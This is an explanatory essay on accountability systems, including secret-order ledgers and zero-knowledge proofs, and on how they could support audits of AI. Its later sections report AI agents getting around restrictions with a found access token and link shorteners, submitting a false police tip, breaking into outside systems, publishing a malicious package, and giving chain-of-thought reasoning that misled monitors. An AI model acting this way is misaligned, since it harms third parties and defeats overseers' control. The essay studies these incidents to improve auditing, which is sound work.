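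If Carol used HTTPA software to download the picture, the log records that she received it and accepted the rule. The photographer still has to find the advertisement, but can then connect it to her. If Carol edits and publishes the picture with other software, the record of its use becomes incomplete, and it is hard to tell who broke the rule. In Seneviratne's earlier paper, *Augmenting the Web with Accountability* (2012), the network identifies Carol even though she does not use HTTPA software at all. The paper does not explain how the network would detect what she did, so the later account is more convincing.

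HTTPA therefore suits organisations that already have reasons to cooperate, such as hospitals that exchange patients. It offers much less protection against someone who plans to misuse the data from the start.

### Accountability for secret orders

Sometimes the public needs to check a process whose records have to stay secret. US police can ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a user's data. The judge often seals the order, keeping it from the public so that the suspect does not find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many of these orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. In 2016 US law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data, affecting 57,392 accounts.

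Years after the projects that built AIR and HTTPA, Frankle, Park, Daniel Shaar, Weitzner and Shafi Goldwasser designed a system for this problem that uses cryptography in place of AIR (*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, 2018). Goldwasser is a cryptographer who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. According to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*, she developed many of the technical methods, and the approach builds on the accountable systems research that Weitzner led.

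Suppose a judge lets the police obtain data from one email account. The judge's computer combines the address m₁ with a long random number r₁ and puts both through a hash function H, which turns them into a short string:

c₁ = H(m₁, r₁)

The judge posts c₁ and the date the seal expires on a public ledger that nobody can edit. The string c₁ is a *commitment*. Nobody can work out the address from it, and the random number stops people from testing guesses. The judge also can't substitute another address later, because it would produce a different string. When the seal expires, the judge can reveal m₁ and r₁, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the judge forgets, the public can see the overdue entry and ask for the order.

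The police then send their request to the company and post their own commitment, c₂ = H(m₂, r₂). They have to show, without revealing the account, that it is the one the judge approved. To do this, they post a *zero-knowledge proof*, a short piece of data that lets anyone check that the police know values for which both commitments are correct and m₁ = m₂, but reveals nothing else about those values. If the police had asked for a different account, they could not produce a valid proof. The company posts a similar commitment and proof for the data it hands over.

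A proof that points to c₁ could reveal which judge approved the request and when. The police can instead prove that their request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders without showing which one.

Courts could also publish joint statistics by using secure multi-party computation. Each judge splits a number, such as how many orders they issued, into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 regional appeals courts. With only three courts, a judge who had issued 7 orders might send them 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7. Each court adds up the shares it receives from the judges, and the courts' sums together give the national total. Nobody can recover one judge's number unless all the courts' servers are compromised. A longer calculation can show, for example, how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google data.

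Frankle and colleagues measured how long the main steps took. There are about 900 federal judges.

| Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Total, with every judge taking part directly | 300 judges | nearly 8 minutes |
| Total, through 12 appeals courts | 1,000 judges | under 20 seconds |
| Creating a proof | short to long messages | a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one order | longest message | a few milliseconds |
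| Checking a match among many orders | 1,000 orders | about a third of a second |

Counting how many judges exceeded a threshold was much slower and took tens of minutes for large groups, which is still acceptable for a report that appears once or twice a year. The researchers simulated all the courts on one powerful computer with random data, and their times for the 12-court method exclude the wait for the shares to arrive. The results show that the computation is fast enough, but the researchers didn't test whether hundreds of courthouses could run the system reliably.

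The proofs the researchers implemented also check less than AIR was designed to. They can show that two secret records match, but not that the judge had good grounds for the order. AIR could apply a statute's conditions and explain the result, whereas a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide the facts it relies on. The researchers expected that others could add more complex checks, and they left punishment to the legal system.

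More seriously, the police and a company could agree to post nothing to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make the ledger match what happened. If only one of the two is dishonest, the other can report it. If they collude, the researchers rely on a judge to check the ledger when the police use the data as evidence. This leaves a large gap, because many investigations never lead to charges.

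### Did anyone adopt the systems?

The published accounts of the three systems don't mention anyone adopting them, but the latest dates from 2018 and could not cover anything later. The second phase of the fusion center project was meant to put the tools into operational use, but its page gives no outcome. The HTTPA code is on GitHub under *httpa*, with a note that more documentation "will be added soon". According to MIT News, the team behind the surveillance system was still exploring in 2018 whether to build a prototype with particular federal judges.

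Seneviratne hoped that HTTPA would spread as HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, had done with online shopping, but also explained why hospitals might refuse to adopt it. Patients would gain from seeing who had used their records, while hospitals would get no clear benefit and might be sued when the logs revealed a breach. Shops that adopt HTTPS gain customers who trust them with their card numbers, but hospitals have no such incentive to adopt HTTPA, so Seneviratne was probably right that regulation would have to come first.

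### Do people behave better if they expect someone to notice?

Without a deployment, the group could not observe whether accountability changed people's behaviour in ordinary use. The 2008 grant was meant to fund a test of this, but the project's closing report, reproduced on Grantome, mentions no such test and describes only working systems that assess compliance and explain their verdicts.

The nearest thing to one is an experiment in Seneviratne's thesis. Earlier work had shown that in three samples of blogs that used photos from Flickr, between 78% and 94% of the uses broke the licence's requirement to credit the photographer.

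For the experiment, 56 people contributed photographs and chose licences for them. Another 105 people each added a caption to one of the photographs and uploaded it. They then repeated a similar task with a browser tool that displayed the photograph's owner and licence and logged their actions. With the tool, more of them checked the licence, and fewer altered or shared the picture. Contributors had most often chosen a licence that forbade alterations, so this was a move towards compliance.

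But the tool told people the rules as well as recording their actions, and Seneviratne attributed the earlier breaches to people not knowing the licence. Everyone did the task without the tool first, so practice or a guess at the study's purpose could have affected the second round. Seneviratne also asked people what they had done in the first round but used the tool's records for the second.

A proper test would show everyone the licence and tell a randomly chosen half that the owner would see a log of what they did. If that half complied more often, the likely reason would be that they expected to be noticed.

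## What does the work offer to people who audit AI?

People who audit AI systems rarely have the records that an accountable system would keep. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that most auditors work from outside. They feed a system many inputs, measure the outputs and infer how it behaves, much as social scientists in the 1960s tested whether employers obeyed new civil rights laws. In a financial audit, by contrast, the company must hand over its data.

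In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want AI audits to become more like financial audits. Outside experts would have secure access to unpublished company information and use it to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security. These auditors would have logs to compare with policies, and the MIT group designed its systems for that kind of comparison.

Weitzner is not one of the paper's authors. Lawfare's biography of him credits his research with enabling "automated compliance auditing" but does not discuss audits of AI systems. We can infer little from this about his views on auditing AI, so the case for using the work there depends on how well each part suits AI audits.

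### Logs of what an agent did

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as opening web pages or running code. Ordinary software executes each action, so a company can log it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) draws on such records. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four kinds of behaviour it had not intended:

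- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

The case involving restricted data is the best match for a usage rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, while working on a researcher's statistics project, found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database, which avoided a fee. Access control would not stop this, because the server accepts the token, and a rule about purpose would not stop it either, because statistics is a harmless purpose. An auditor would need a rule about authority and a log of where the token came from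 and what the agency had issued it for.

In the link-shortening cases, the log also needs to record which site the agent reached. A program can't determine this from the short address alone, just as the bank's auditor couldn't tell which letter had gone out.

The false police tip was harder to catch with rules. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip about seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

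Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything "destructive". The model left the name and contact fields empty, and the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Whether a false tip is "destructive" is a matter of judgement, so a program that checked the log against these instructions would probably have passed the tip or left it undecided. A ban on submitting forms to the police would have been easy to write if someone had anticipated the need for it.

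ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Logging alone had not brought the tip to anyone's attention. A daily automatic check could have shortened the delay, but only if it used the right rule.

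The volume of records is another obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents, from January. Staff found the missing set of transcripts in August while assembling records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

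Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The MIT group had planned a similar division of labour, but it expected a person to judge the unclear cases. Because a Claude model judged the conduct of Claude models, an outside auditor would want to check a sample of its decisions.

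An accountable system also has to connect a breach to someone who can answer for it, and listing "Claude" as the responsible party doesn't do that. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) discusses two obstacles that apply here. Many people may contribute to a harm without any of them clearly being responsible for it, and people may blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. In the cybersecurity incidents, an outside partner built the tests and Anthropic ran them. A useful log would therefore identify who assigned the task, who wrote the instructions and who controlled the test environment.

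Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. High-risk uses include hiring, so the requirement would cover software that screened Alice's job application. But the Article sets minimum log contents, such as the database searched and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. A hiring log could therefore meet the general requirement and still omit the web records that counted against Alice.

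The Act, passed in 2024, required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this deadline, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

### Why a model's reasoning is not a justification

AIR could explain its verdicts because the reasoner stored the facts and rules behind each conclusion. A language model computes its output from billions of numbers set during training and keeps no such record for an auditor to retrieve. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text known as a chain of thought, but this text is also model output and can omit reasoning that mattered. For this reason, Anthropic calls reading it a useful but imperfect method.

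The most serious of Anthropic's four incidents shows how this can mislead an investigator. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's chain of thought repeatedly included the claim that the model was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this claim and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements.

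Anthropic changed its view after testing the stated reason. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript, edited the evidence in front of it, and observed whether it acted differently. Let A be the harmful action, E the original evidence, and E′ the evidence edited to make clearer that the internet was real. If the model acted because the evidence pointed to a simulation, one would expect

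P(A | E′) < P(A | E).

The edits didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, although its reasoning acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

This resembles what a truth maintenance system does when it withdraws John Doe's address and every conclusion that depends on it. But that system reads the dependency from a record, whereas Anthropic had to estimate it by running the model many times. The experiment also tests only the reasons investigators think to vary, and an outside auditor would need access to the model as well as the transcript.

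An auditor who treats the chain of thought as a justification can be misled in the same way as the investigators. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours.

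Justifications are more useful for explaining the checks on a model than for explaining the model's own behavior. If a rule-based program blocks an agent from using a token, it can show which rule and log entries led to that decision, even though nobody can fully explain why the model tried to use the token.

Truth maintenance systems could also help auditors keep track of their own findings. Because AI systems change constantly, Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Truth maintenance systems are built to do this. Suppose several findings about Claude's safety assume that a test environment was offline. If someone discovers that it was online, the system could withdraw every finding that depends on that assumption, whereas an auditor working from PDF reports would have to search for them by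 hand.

### Language models as translators of law

People had to turn each law into rules for the MIT group's systems, which was slow and prone to error. A language model can draft a formal rule in seconds, but the rule will be wrong if the model misreads the statute.

Metaxa's group measured how accurately chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude describe US abortion law, a complicated area. The researchers built a reference set of the laws, covering procedures, limits by week of pregnancy, and exceptions such as those for sexual assault. They then checked thousands of chatbot answers to questions that people might ask against this set. The average accuracy across the 50 states was about 78%, with 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota. Accuracy was much lower in states with more restrictions.

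These figures measure answers to questions, not the error rate in translating statutes into rules. A faulty rule could do more damage than a faulty answer because a program would repeat the mistake in every case, as it would with the child support rule's threshold of 1,000. But a formal rule is also easier to correct, because a lawyer can inspect it before anyone uses it, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer each time.

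A reference set like Metaxa's would be a good way to test a drafted rule. The auditor could run the rule on every combination of state, week and exception and compare the results with the known answers. The test cases need to include people whose outcome depends on how the law is read, unlike the parolee in the fusion center prototype.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to compare a company's conduct with its own safety policies and good industry practice, as well as with regulation. A company can write a policy that is easy to satisfy, so the paper says auditors should be able to set their own criteria. That is a better safeguard than translating a weak policy more accurately.

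### Auditing what a company will not publish

AI companies keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

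METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, shows how the terms work in practice. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

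Like the public ledger in the 2018 system for sealed court orders, those disclosure rights let the public learn that something is missing. But the judge's commitment in that system also rules out a later substitution, whereas readers of a blacked-out passage can't check that a text released years later is the original. The court's seal also has an expiry date, while a trade secret has no natural end date.

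METR could easily use this kind of commitment. It could publish a hash of each redacted passage combined with a random number, and anyone could verify the passage if Anthropic later agreed to release it. This would prove that nobody had changed the text, but not that the text supported METR's conclusion. A zero-knowledge proof would not help much with that either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the conclusion depends on expert judgement, which such a proof can't check.

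The larger weakness is that the company controls the logs. An AI developer could leave out a transcript without anyone's help, whereas keeping a police request off the courts' ledger would take collusion. Anthropic's first search left out a set by mistake, and an auditor who received only the transcripts from that search would have had no obvious way to notice.

Commitments could narrow this gap too. A company could post one hash each day covering all of that day's transcripts. If it later gave an auditor an incomplete set, the hash would not match. The company could still omit a transcript before computing the hash, so the auditor would also need to inspect the software that creates the logs.

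Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that indicate how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them than at higher levels. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also propose giving the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a redacted one to the public. This would improve on releasing only a redacted report, because someone with authority over the company could examine the evidence.

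Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability requires an enforceable duty to explain oneself to someone who can judge the answer, with possible sanctions. METR can judge and publish, but it lacks the authority to impose legal penalties, which would have to come from courts or regulators.

### Harms that no rule names

A check against written rules can find only the breaches that those rules define. This limits its use for auditing AI, because some of the most serious risks concern what a model could or would do in situations that have not yet arisen. A dangerous capability may not appear in a log until someone uses it, and there may be no rule against having it.

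Auditors therefore also need to test models directly. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Testing, like rule-writing, depends on someone thinking of the right situation, and Anthropic did not expect this result because its earlier tests had never combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

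Other harms are visible in a system's results before any law forbids them. Cooper and colleagues point to manipulation and some forms of automated discrimination as harms the law does not yet fully recognise. An early example comes from SABRE, a flight booking system American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern, although there was not yet a rule that a compliance program could have checked. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".
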